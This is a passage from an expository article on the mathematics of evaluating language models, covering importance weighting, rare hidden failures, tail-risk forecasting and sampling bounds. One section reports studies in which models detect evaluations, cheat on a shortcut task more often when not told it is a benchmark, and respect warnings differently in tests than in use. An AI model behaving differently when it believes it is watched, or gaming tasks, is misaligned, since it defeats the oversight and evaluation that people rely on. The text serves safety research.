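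This construction requires error rates between 0 and 1, so no weight may exceed a constant times S/ε. In the hospital example, the proof's constant gives a limit of 2.5, and the largest weight is 2, so the theorem applies. The theorem's constants are too small to be useful in practice (in this example it proves only that an evaluator needs at least one query), but it does show that the number of queries must grow in proportion to S. The same order of growth holds for evaluators who choose queries adaptively, under a similar condition on the prompts they end up asking.

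The condition on the weights matters because a few prompts underrepresented in q can inflate the χ² divergence. Suppose 1% of a hospital's questions concern a topic that accounts for one prompt in a million under q. Those prompts have a weight of 10,000, which raises the mean square weight to about 101, so the protocol would need about 50 times as many queries as in the original example. But ignoring the topic would change the hospital's average error by at most 0.01. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound holds without the condition, and suggest that a "truncated" version of the radius might close the gap.

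The factor of log m that comes from the union bound is necessary. The proof uses environments much like the hospitals, each consisting of half the items on a list, with any two sharing about a quarter of the list. The model does slightly worse on the items in one of the m halves and slightly better on the rest. Anyone who can estimate all m average errors accurately can work out which half it is. Each answer gives order ε² of information about which half it is, and identifying one of m possibilities takes order log m, so evaluators need order (log m)/ε² queries even though V is at most 1.

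### Infinitely many environments

When the family is infinite, the protocol needs a substitute for m. Wu and colleagues replace the family with a finite *cover*, a list of environments chosen so that every environment in the family is close to one on the list. They measure closeness by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any set of prompts. Because errors lie between 0 and 1, two environments at distance ε/2 have average errors within ε/2 of each other. If every environment in the family is within ε/2 of one on the list, evaluators can run the protocol on the list with accuracy ε/2 and use the nearest member's estimate for each environment not on it. The number of prompts needed depends on the cover's radius and the logarithm of the list's length.

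Their example is a family of random binary strings. We can picture each prompt as a patient record with k yes-or-no findings, each present independently with probability θ. Each θ between 0 and 1 defines a different environment, and sicker populations have a higher θ. Changing θ by a small amount t moves the distribution by at most kt in total variation, so a grid of order k/ε values of θ covers the whole family to within ε.

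To bound the radius, they choose a q that gives each record a probability proportional to the highest probability it has under any θ. No weight then exceeds the sum of those highest probabilities over all records, called the *Shtarkov sum*, and neither does the mean square of the weights. For k = 100 there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, but the Shtarkov sum is only about 13. In general it grows like √k, roughly because two values of θ less than about 1/√k apart produce records that are hard to tell apart. The total cost is therefore of order

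√k · log(k/(εδ)) / ε²,

with no assumption about how the model's error depends on the record.

The previous section's calculation for weighted averages also applies to another infinite family, which Wu and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose hospitals may use the 50 drugs in any proportions, but the prompts about a given drug have the same distribution everywhere. Each hospital's weights then depend only on the drug, so they lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. Over all hospitals whose weights have a mean square of at most 2, the expected squared worst miss is at most 50 × 2/n. With 10,000 queries, the root-mean-square worst miss is at most 0.1. We don't have to list the hospitals in advance, and a new hospital only needs to know its own mix of drugs.

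### When nobody can compute the weights

All these results assume that evaluators know the environments. The protocol requires them to calculate pᵢ(x)/q(x) for every prompt they draw, which is easy for binary strings with a known θ. But nobody can write down the probability that a hospital's staff will type a particular paragraph.

A practical substitute is to calculate weights from a few recorded features, as the hospital example did with the name of the drug. This corrects the mix of drugs but leaves every other difference in place. If a children's hospital asks about warfarin doses for infants and the sample's warfarin questions concern adults, doubling the weight of those questions will not reveal the error on infants. The weighted sample represents an imagined hospital that asks about the same mix of drugs as the real one, but for different patients. The bias can be as large as the total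 variation distance between the two hospitals' prompt distributions, and more queries do not reduce it.

An even more basic problem for outside evaluators is that they rarely see real users' prompts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured how well public conversations can substitute for them. They took about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat dataset in 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. An automated judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour. The researchers compared the frequency of each kind with its frequency in OpenAI's own traffic, which they estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

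The rates in the two sources were correlated, and 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A behaviour that occurred in 0.1% of real conversations might therefore have a predicted rate from about 0.01% to 1.1%. Sheahan and Carroll regard this as surprisingly good for data two to three years old. The errors were only 1.86 times larger than those of predictions from OpenAI's private conversations. For six kinds of failure linked to agentic use, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few such conversations, and reweighting can't add prompts that the sample lacks.

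### Models that recognise a test

Importance weighting also assumes that the model has the same error function in every environment, including the evaluation. A model that detects an evaluation and behaves differently in it violates this assumption. If a prompt is just the question, the model has one error function during tests and another in deployment, and reweighting test prompts can only average the first. We could instead define a prompt as everything the model sees, including any clues that it is being tested. The model then has a single error function, but deployment prompts lack those clues, so q assigns these prompts zero probability and V is infinite. Under either definition, no reweighting of the test results recovers the error in deployment.

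When asked, models can often distinguish evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions, chosen to suit that model, about where a transcript came from. The study scored models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use (guessing gives 0.5). Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three proprietary families. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* builds on, had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts.

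An AUROC of A implies that the total variation distance between evaluation and deployment transcripts is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is 0.53 for A = 0.89. Any guarantee that relied on evaluation and deployment being close, as the covering argument does, would therefore need a margin of more than 50 percentage points. However, not all of this distance is due to signs of testing, because the transcripts also differ in topic and in which model wrote the replies. *EvalDetectBench* attributes 11.25% of the variance in the models' ratings of deployment transcripts to which model generated them.

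Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted and acting on it. Anthropic looked for the latter in Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, which means the examination linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these percentages don't give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, and correcting the error estimate would require both.

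Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This is a tentative result from a single task, but it shows why a larger sample would not help. An evaluator who included that line in every prompt would estimate the 7% rate more precisely with more runs, but would still miss the 34% rate. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a Claude system card reporting that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed one internal representation that distinguishes testing from conversation.

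OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction when Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

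The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases were matched to real cases only approximately.

If the average errors in testing and deployment differ by up to Δ, then an estimate accurate to within ε for the test is accurate only to within ε + Δ for deployment. With gaps like those in the OpenAI study, a margin of 0.1 would grow to between 0.2 and 0.47. Evaluators can't learn Δ from the test alone, and because of the conflicting results, they can't assume which of the two average errors is larger. Comparisons between models may carry over to deployment better than the estimates themselves. OpenAI's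 *How we measure alignment* notes that models with higher scores on the warnings test tended to do better in production.

A more promising approach is to make the test prompts match real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took de-identified conversations from earlier deployments and had a new model write the next reply. The study covered four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at real usage. Models classified a conversation as a test about as often in these simulations as in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. If the simulated prompts had the same distribution as future users' prompts, no detector could tell the two apart better than chance,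 and Hoeffding's inequality would apply without weights.

In agentic tasks, however, another language model has to simulate tool responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can still reveal that the setting is artificial. The method also relies on conversations with an earlier model, so it misses whatever users start asking once the new model is released.

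## Why can passing many tests not rule out rare failures?

Suppose a model answers 738 random medication questions and gets every one right. Hoeffding's inequality puts its failure rate below 5%, but for a perfect record a direct calculation gives a better bound. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

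p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. After 738 passes, the bound is about 0.4%.

A chatbot that answers a million medication questions a day with a 0.4% failure rate would give 4,000 wrong answers daily. To bring the bound down to one in a million, evaluators need three million passes in a row, and a single failure among them raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of prompts tested. The bound never reaches zero, so it can't support the claim that the model never fails.

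Assuming that the model is simple might close this gap. A long list of arbitrary exceptions takes a long description, so perhaps a model with a short description could not have failures that millions of tests all miss.

### Hiding failures in a small circuit

Wu and colleagues show that this hope fails for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Let each input be a string of n bits, and let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 if it passes. The evaluator may choose inputs at random or in response to earlier answers, but sees only passes and failures. Suppose the evaluator makes at most T queries and wants to know the number of failing inputs to within M. The theorem says that if

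T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

then no evaluator can do this with probability at least 2/3 for every small circuit, where "small" means that the number of gates is at most some constant times n. The proof has four steps.

1. Toss a coin. On heads, the model never fails. On tails, it fails on exactly 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, reading the bit strings as whole numbers, and the block starts at a random place.
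2. Take an evaluator that uses no randomness. As long as every answer is a pass, its next query is predictable, so there is a fixed list of at most T inputs that it will try before it sees a failure.
3. The block contains any given input with probability of at most about (2M + 1)/2ⁿ. It therefore contains something on the list with probability of at most about T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which is at most 1/4. With probability of about 3/4 or more, the flawed model passes every test.
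4. After seeing only passes, the evaluator must name a number. A number up to M is too low by more than M for the flawed model, and a number above M is too high by more than M for the perfect one. Either way, the evaluator is wrong with probability of at least about 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

A randomised evaluator is equivalent to a random choice among evaluators of this kind, so its average error probability is also about 3/8 or more. It must therefore err on some model with at least that probability, which exceeds the permitted 1/3. The flawed model is also a small circuit, because recognising the block takes two comparisons, "x is at least a" and "x is at most b", and comparing an n-bit number with a fixed number takes about one gate per bit.

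For example, two whole numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million) make a 40-bit input, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible addition problems, about 1.1 trillion. With M = 500, the inequality holds for T up to 2³⁸/1,001, or about 270 million. An evaluator could ask the model that many problems, choosing each based on the earlier answers, and still not reliably distinguish a perfect adder from one that fails on a block of 1,001 problems. The block might be 700,001 plus every number from 3,000 to 4,000. About 80 gates are enough to recognise this block, so the evaluator would have asked over three million questions per gate.

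Simple sampling comes close to this limit, since about 1.2 billion random problems would hit the block with probability 2/3. To certify that there are no failures at all, we set M = 0, and the theorem rules out success even with 2³⁸ queries, a quarter of all possible problems.

None of this affects estimates of average error. A block of 1,001 failures makes up less than one in a billion of the problems, and 500 failures make up even less, so the perfect and flawed adders have almost the same average error. A random sample of 738 problems is still enough to estimate either average to within 0.05. The adders differ in their worst-case error and in their error for anyone who needs sums from the block.

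The theorem also assumes a black box. An engineer who could read the 80 gates would find the block quickly. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks and transformers, the architecture of most language models, but they have proved them only for circuits.

### A class of models that cannot hide failures

The outcome changes if the failures must be widespread. Wu and colleagues give the example of *parity functions*. Each one is defined by a set S of bit positions, and f(x) is 1, meaning the model fails, if x has an odd number of ones in those positions. If S is empty, the model never fails. If S contains at least one position, the model fails on exactly half of all inputs, because flipping the bit at that position always reverses the result.

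Five random inputs therefore expose a flawed model with probability 31/32, or about 97%. An evaluator who tries the 40 strings that contain a single 1 can tell from the failures exactly which positions are in S.

The number of possible models has nothing to do with this. On 40-bit inputs there are 2⁴⁰ parity functions, and there are almost exactly as many ways to place a block of 1,001 failures. Random testing works for parity functions because a flawed one fails often, whereas a model with a hidden block can be flawed and almost never fail. (For subspaces of error functions, the Nikol'skii constant measures how far a function can concentrate its size on a few prompts in this way.)

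Nobody has yet shown that language models' failures are spread out like those of a parity function. An evaluator who sees no failures in many tests and concludes that the model has none is assuming something similar.

### Scores that rare events can decide

Rare events can distort even an average score if one outcome can contribute an unlimited amount. The KL divergence of a model's distribution q from a reference distribution r is the average under r of ln(r(x)/q(x)). An output that is possible under r but nearly impossible under q adds a huge term. The Rényi divergences average a power of the same ratio and have the same weakness. Aiyer and colleagues used this weakness in their proof, mentioned earlier, that even a rough ranking by these measures is impossible.

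Their construction needs only three outputs. Two models both give almost all their probability to a common output. On the two rare outputs, A and B, they disagree:

- the first model gives A probability η and B probability ηe^(−M);
- the second gives A probability ηe^(−M) and B probability η.

A coin toss decides which of the two models is also the reference. That model has a KL divergence of 0, and the other has one of about ηM, which is 2 if η is one in a million and M is two million. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains A or B with probability of at most about 0.2%. When it contains neither, it looks the same whichever model is the reference, so any method of ranking the models is wrong half the time. A larger sample doesn't help, because for any sample size there is an η small enough that A and B will probably not appear. Allowing the ranking to be off by some factor doesn't help either,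 since any multiple of 0 is still 0.

This matters in practice because *perplexity*, a common score for language models, depends on the average of −ln q(x) over held-out text. In expectation, that average ranks models in the same order as the KL divergence. The example is extreme, since one model gives a possible output a probability of about e^(−2,000,000). If we could assume that the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities never exceeds 100, then A and B together could shift the comparison by at most about 0.0002, and Hoeffding's inequality would apply. But we can't confirm that assumption from the sample.

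Cutting off the large terms does not fix the problem alone. Aiyer and colleagues consider the *coverage profile*, the total probability the reference gives to outputs that it makes at least N times as likely as the model does. Suppose N = 2 and the model gives some output a probability of 0.45. If the reference gives it 0.9, the ratio is exactly 2 and the profile is 0.9, but if the reference gives it slightly less, the profile is 0. No sample of fixed size can reliably distinguish two such references if they are close enough. Aiyer and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the ratios stay away from N and that every possible output has at least some minimum probability under the reference, which excludes very rare outputs.

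### Extrapolating from near misses

The main practical way to address missed failures is to study how close the tested prompts came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can pass a test and still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. Evaluators can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same prompt. If the behaviour is one specific output, they can calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities.

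Jones and colleagues aim to forecast the largest elicitation probabilities among many prompts from the largest among a few. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ grows. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. Under this assumption, if Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

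Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 prompts shows that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If Q is the threshold, −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. If it falls by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer, it will reach 6.1 and then 4.1. About one prompt in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%, both far higher than for any prompt in the evaluation.

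Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts and compared them with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Typical error, straight-line tail | Typical error, bell curve |
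|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000–90,000 prompts | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Fraction of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

In the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average error of 47. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the straight-line method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some prompt would have an elicitation probability above 0.5.

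The straight line is an assumption used in place of the missing data. By a theorem in extreme value theory, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail of this shape, but elicitation scores are not guaranteed to belong to it. Jones and colleagues motivate the assumption by analogy with how language models improve as training grows, then test it experimentally. They note that forecasts from ten points are sensitive to which prompts are in the evaluation, and that they tested deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation.

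The method would miss a block of failures that the test prompts didn't sample. The elicitation probabilities outside the block could follow a perfect straight line, and the ten highest would still contain no information about the block. Extrapolation works if the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the test, but not if they are of a different kind, such as prompts containing a particular phrase that triggers the behaviour. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

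### Making rare events common in order to count them

Another approach is to estimate very small probabilities without waiting for the events to occur. Jones and colleagues cite an early example, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). It estimated the probability that a prompt from a synthetic distribution makes a particular token the model's top choice. Newer work covers whole answers instead of single tokens.

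Even for a fixed prompt, a small probability of failure matters when the model is sampled many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

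Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance weighting, this time on answers instead of prompts. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, calculated from the difference between safe and unsafe examples. They sample answers from this version and reweight the harmful ones to estimate their probability under the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. But they found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts.

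Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They train the model with a signal that rewards outputs for getting closer to the event, so they don't need any examples of it to start. They tested the method on over 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, small by current standards.

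Both methods can go wrong because the altered model may produce the event in only some of the ways it can happen. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and happens equally often through two kinds of output, but the altered model almost always produces the first kind. Most sets of samples will then give an estimate of about half the true probability, because the other half would appear only in a very rare sample with an enormous weight. Repeated estimates can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

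*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's answers. RareTrap turns random points in a low-dimensional space into prompts and gives each answer a severity score, such as its length. It keeps the prompts with the most severe answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as severe, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a million, because the fractions multiply. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations.

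This approach relies on moderately bad prompts leading to very bad ones. They can't lead to a hidden block of failing prompts, because every prompt outside the block passes equally well. The probabilities also refer to an artificial prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues present them as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

### Can a user make a rare behaviour likely?

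A probability of one in a billion is less reassuring if a user can raise it by choosing the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that this is possible under certain assumptions. Their framework, *behaviour expectation bounds*, scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and studies the model's average score after a given prompt. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

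P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component and α is its weight before any prompt, which may be tiny.

A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds of the bad component become α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s), so text that is typical of the bad component makes that component more likely to produce what follows. Suppose each further sentence of such text adds on average more than β to the logarithm of the odds. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of

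(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score to within ε of the upper limit they assume for the bad component's score. With α = 10⁻⁹, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, six sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences, because α enters through its logarithm.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋. Feeding the chat model sentences from the copy made it behave badly too. They had predicted from their fitted values that this would take three sentences, and it took about that many. However, the copy is only a proxy, since nobody can extract the true components from a model.

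The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The bad component has to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and the model has to treat each sentence of the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. Together these come close to assuming that the model has a persistent tendency to behave badly that a prompt can bring out. Some models have no such component. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and produce a bad sentence with probability α each time, independently. The chance of k bad sentences in a row is then αᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. If the model had a component with a fixed weight that always produced bad sentences, that chance would never fall below the weight. The model is therefore not a mixture of the required kind, and because it ignores its prompt, no prompt can make bad sentences more common.

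## When does error on sampled prompts determine the error over all prompts?

Millions of tests can miss a block of failures because the error on one prompt need not imply anything about the error on another. If the error function lies in an N-dimensional subspace, the errors on different prompts are related. Suppose that in the medication example the error depends only on the language and the phrasing. The subspace then has 20 dimensions, one for each combination of language and phrasing. Every question with the same combination has the same error, so measuring the error on a question about warfarin also gives the error for the other 49 drugs in that language and phrasing.

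If evaluators know such a subspace, how many prompts must they test before a small error on the sample guarantees a small error over all prompts?

### From sine waves to any subspace

Mathematicians first answered this question in the 1930s for trigonometric polynomials, which are weighted sums of sines and cosines up to some frequency n. They form a subspace of dimension 2n + 1. Bernstein showed in 1931–32 that their values at finitely many evenly spaced points bound their maximum norm. Marcinkiewicz proved a similar result for a range of norms, including the root-mean-square norm, and Zygmund extended the theory in 1937.

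For example, suppose a model's error varied over the day as a + b cos t + c sin t, where t goes from 0 to 2π over 24 hours. The mean squared error of three measurements taken eight hours apart would exactly equal the mean squared error over the whole day, whatever a, b and c are.

Such results matter for numerical computation. *Sampling discretization of integral norms* (Dai, Prymak and colleagues, 2020) explains that a standard way to solve a continuous problem is to look for an approximate solution in a finite-dimensional subspace and measure its error with a norm. A computer can use only finitely many points to evaluate that norm.

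Prompts have no geometry that would let us space them evenly, as we can with points on a circle. A theorem Rudelson proved in 1999 about submatrices of orthogonal matrices removes the need for even spacing. It implies that order N log N points are enough for many N-dimensional subspaces of functions on a finite set, and Temlyakov later extended the result to any probability space. The version in the 2026 survey by Dai and colleagues places only one condition on the functions in the subspace, a limit on how sharply they can peak.

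### How sharply can the error peak?

The *Nikol'skii constant*, K, expresses this limit. It is the smallest number for which every function f in the subspace satisfies

‖f‖∞ ≤ √(KN) · ‖f‖₂.

To calculate K, write f as a₁u₁ + … + a_Nu_N, using the same kind of basis as for the weighted averages earlier, so that its mean square is a₁² + … + a_N². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f(x)² is at most this mean square multiplied by

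F(x) = u₁(x)² + … + u_N(x)²,

and for each prompt x some function in the subspace reaches the limit. KN is therefore the largest value of F. Since each uᵢ² averages 1, F averages N, so K is at least 1. It equals 1 when F has the same value on every prompt.

In the medication example, F(x) is 1 divided by the mass of the combination that x belongs to. If the 20 combinations have equal mass, F is 20 everywhere and K = 1. But suppose the four languages account for 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of prompts, and the five phrasings are equally common in each language. The rarest combinations then have a mass of 0.2%, so KN = 500 and K = 25. For subspaces built by multiplying functions of independent attributes, Dai and Temlyakov (2021), in *Sampling discretization of integral norms and its application*, give a general upper limit on the combined K, which is the product of the attributes' separate constants.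 Here those constants are 25 for language and 1 for phrasing.

K can also be 1 in much larger subspaces. Suppose 40 independent yes-or-no features describe each prompt, each present half the time, and the error is the sum of a constant, an effect for each feature and an effect for each pair of features. That gives 1 + 40 + 780 terms, so N = 821. If we code each feature as +1 or −1, we can use the constant 1, the 40 codes and their 780 pairwise products as the basis. The square of every basis function is then 1 on every prompt, so F is 821 everywhere and K = 1.

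### A theorem for random prompts

Dai and colleagues prove the following result. Let evaluators draw m prompts independently from μ, where

m ≥ 3AKN ln N / ε²

and A is any number above 1. Then with probability at least 1 − 2N^(1−A), every function f in the subspace satisfies

(1 − ε)‖f‖₂² ≤ (f(x₁)² + … + f(x_m)²)/m ≤ (1 + ε)‖f‖₂².

For N = 20, K = 1, ε = 0.5 and A = 2, this means that with about 1,440 prompts, the mean square over the sample has a 90% probability of being between half and one and a half times the true mean square. Raising the probability to 95% requires about 1,600 prompts, or about 40,000 if ε is also reduced to 0.1. In the example with 40 features, a probability of 95% with ε = 0.5 requires about 102,000 prompts, out of roughly a trillion combinations of features.

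With 20 combinations of equal mass, the theorem's guarantee is a condition on how many prompts each combination gets. Every function in the subspace is constant on each combination, so the sampled mean square is within 50% of the true value for all such functions exactly when each combination gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times its expected number of prompts. For 1,440 prompts, the expected number is 72, so each combination must get between 36 and 108. A direct calculation shows that about 600 prompts achieve the same accuracy with probability 0.9, so the general formula gives more than twice as many prompts as this case needs.

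The factor ln N is unavoidable for random samples. *Empirical Approximation of L_p Norms* (Dai, Kosov and Murasko, 2026) shows this with N equally likely points and the subspace of all functions on them. If the sample misses one point, it cannot distinguish a function that is nonzero only at that point from the zero function. Drawing every point at least once takes about N ln N draws on average when N is large (the coupon collector's problem). For 20 combinations, the average is about 72 draws.

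### Why one sample works for every function

The proof reduces a claim about infinitely many functions to a claim about one random matrix.

1. Write f as a₁u₁ + … + a_Nu_N, so that its true mean square is a₁² + … + a_N².
2. For each pair i and k, calculate the average of uᵢ(x)u_k(x) over the sampled prompts. These averages form an N × N matrix, T, called the sampled *Gram matrix*. The sampled mean square of f is the sum of aᵢa_kTᵢ_k over all i and k.
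3. Over all functions in the subspace, the ratio of the sampled to the true mean square ranges from the smallest eigenvalue of T to the largest. It is therefore enough to show that every eigenvalue lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The expected value of T is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1.
4. T is a sum of m independent matrices, one for each prompt. The matrix for prompt x has a single nonzero eigenvalue, F(x)/m, which is at most KN/m, so no single prompt can change T by much. An inequality that Tropp published in 2012 then limits the chance that T is far from its expected value. The smallest eigenvalue is at most 1 − ε with probability at most N exp(−ε²m/(2KN)), and the largest is at least 1 + ε with probability at most N exp(−ε²m/(2(1 + ε)KN)).
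5. For ε up to 1/2, each of these probabilities is at most N exp(−ε²m/(3KN)). Adding them and substituting the value of m gives 2N^(1−A).

Tropp's inequality extends the usual bounds on sums of independent numbers to sums of matrices. The factor N resembles the one a union bound over N directions would give. In the example with 20 equal combinations and 1,440 prompts, T has zeros off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the number of prompts in one combination divided by 72.

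### What the theorem adds to a plain average

For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean square error to within an additive margin, without assuming a subspace. The theorem bounds it to within a percentage of its value, which is far more precise when the error is small.

Suppose evaluators can measure e(x) exactly and find a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on 1,600 prompts, with N = 20 and K = 1. With ε = 0.5, the true mean square is at most twice the sampled one, so the true norm is at most 0.0142. By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound for slices, the mean error is then at most about 0.14 on every slice of mass 1%. To reach the same bound on the norm without using the subspace, evaluators would have to show that the true mean square is within 0.0001 of the observed value. They would need about 150 million prompts with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 120,000 with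 a Chernoff bound, which uses the fact that the average is small.

The subspace makes such a difference because it limits how large the error on any one prompt can be. If K = 1 and N = 20, the squared error on any prompt is at most 20 times its average, so a few very large errors that the sample misses can't account for most of the mean square.

The same prompts also work for every model whose error lies in the subspace. A laboratory could draw 1,600 prompts once and use them to compare a thousand models, with no extra prompts or union bound. For the weighted averages in an earlier section, the error function had to be fixed before the sample was drawn. Here the inequality covers all functions in the subspace, so it still applies to a model that developers changed after seeing the results, provided the changed model's error is also in the subspace.

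The theorem does not solve the problem of training on the test, because it assumes that the model's error function lies in the subspace. If developers patch the model on the 1,600 sampled prompts alone, its error no longer depends only on language and phrasing. The new error function then lies outside the subspace, and the theorem does not apply.

### The price of a rare failure

Failures can be rare even when the error function lies in the subspace. Suppose the subspace contains the indicator of a set of prompts with mass q. Its maximum norm is 1 and its root-mean-square norm is √q. The Nikol'skii inequality then gives 1 ≤ √(KN) · √q, or

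KN ≥ 1/q.

If q is one in a million, KN is at least a million. With N = 20, ε = 0.5 and A = 2 as before, the required number of prompts rises from about 1,440 to about 72 million.

Much of this increase is unavoidable with random prompts, since even 2.3 million of them would leave a 10% chance of missing the rare set entirely.

The inequality also implies that a subspace with KN = 20 contains no indicator of a set with mass below 5%. An evaluator who assumes N = 20 and K = 1 has therefore already ruled out a model that always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails elsewhere. The block of 1,001 failing addition problems in the previous section has a mass of about one in 1.1 billion, so any subspace containing its indicator would have a KN of at least about 1.1 billion.

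A large N does not prevent this in the example with 40 features. The subspace contains the indicator of "features 1 and 2 are both present", which covers a quarter of all prompts, but no indicator of a failure that occurs only when three particular features are all present. Such a failure would affect one prompt in eight. The 102,000 prompts guarantee an accurate norm only if no failures of this kind exist.

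### Choosing prompts to match the subspace

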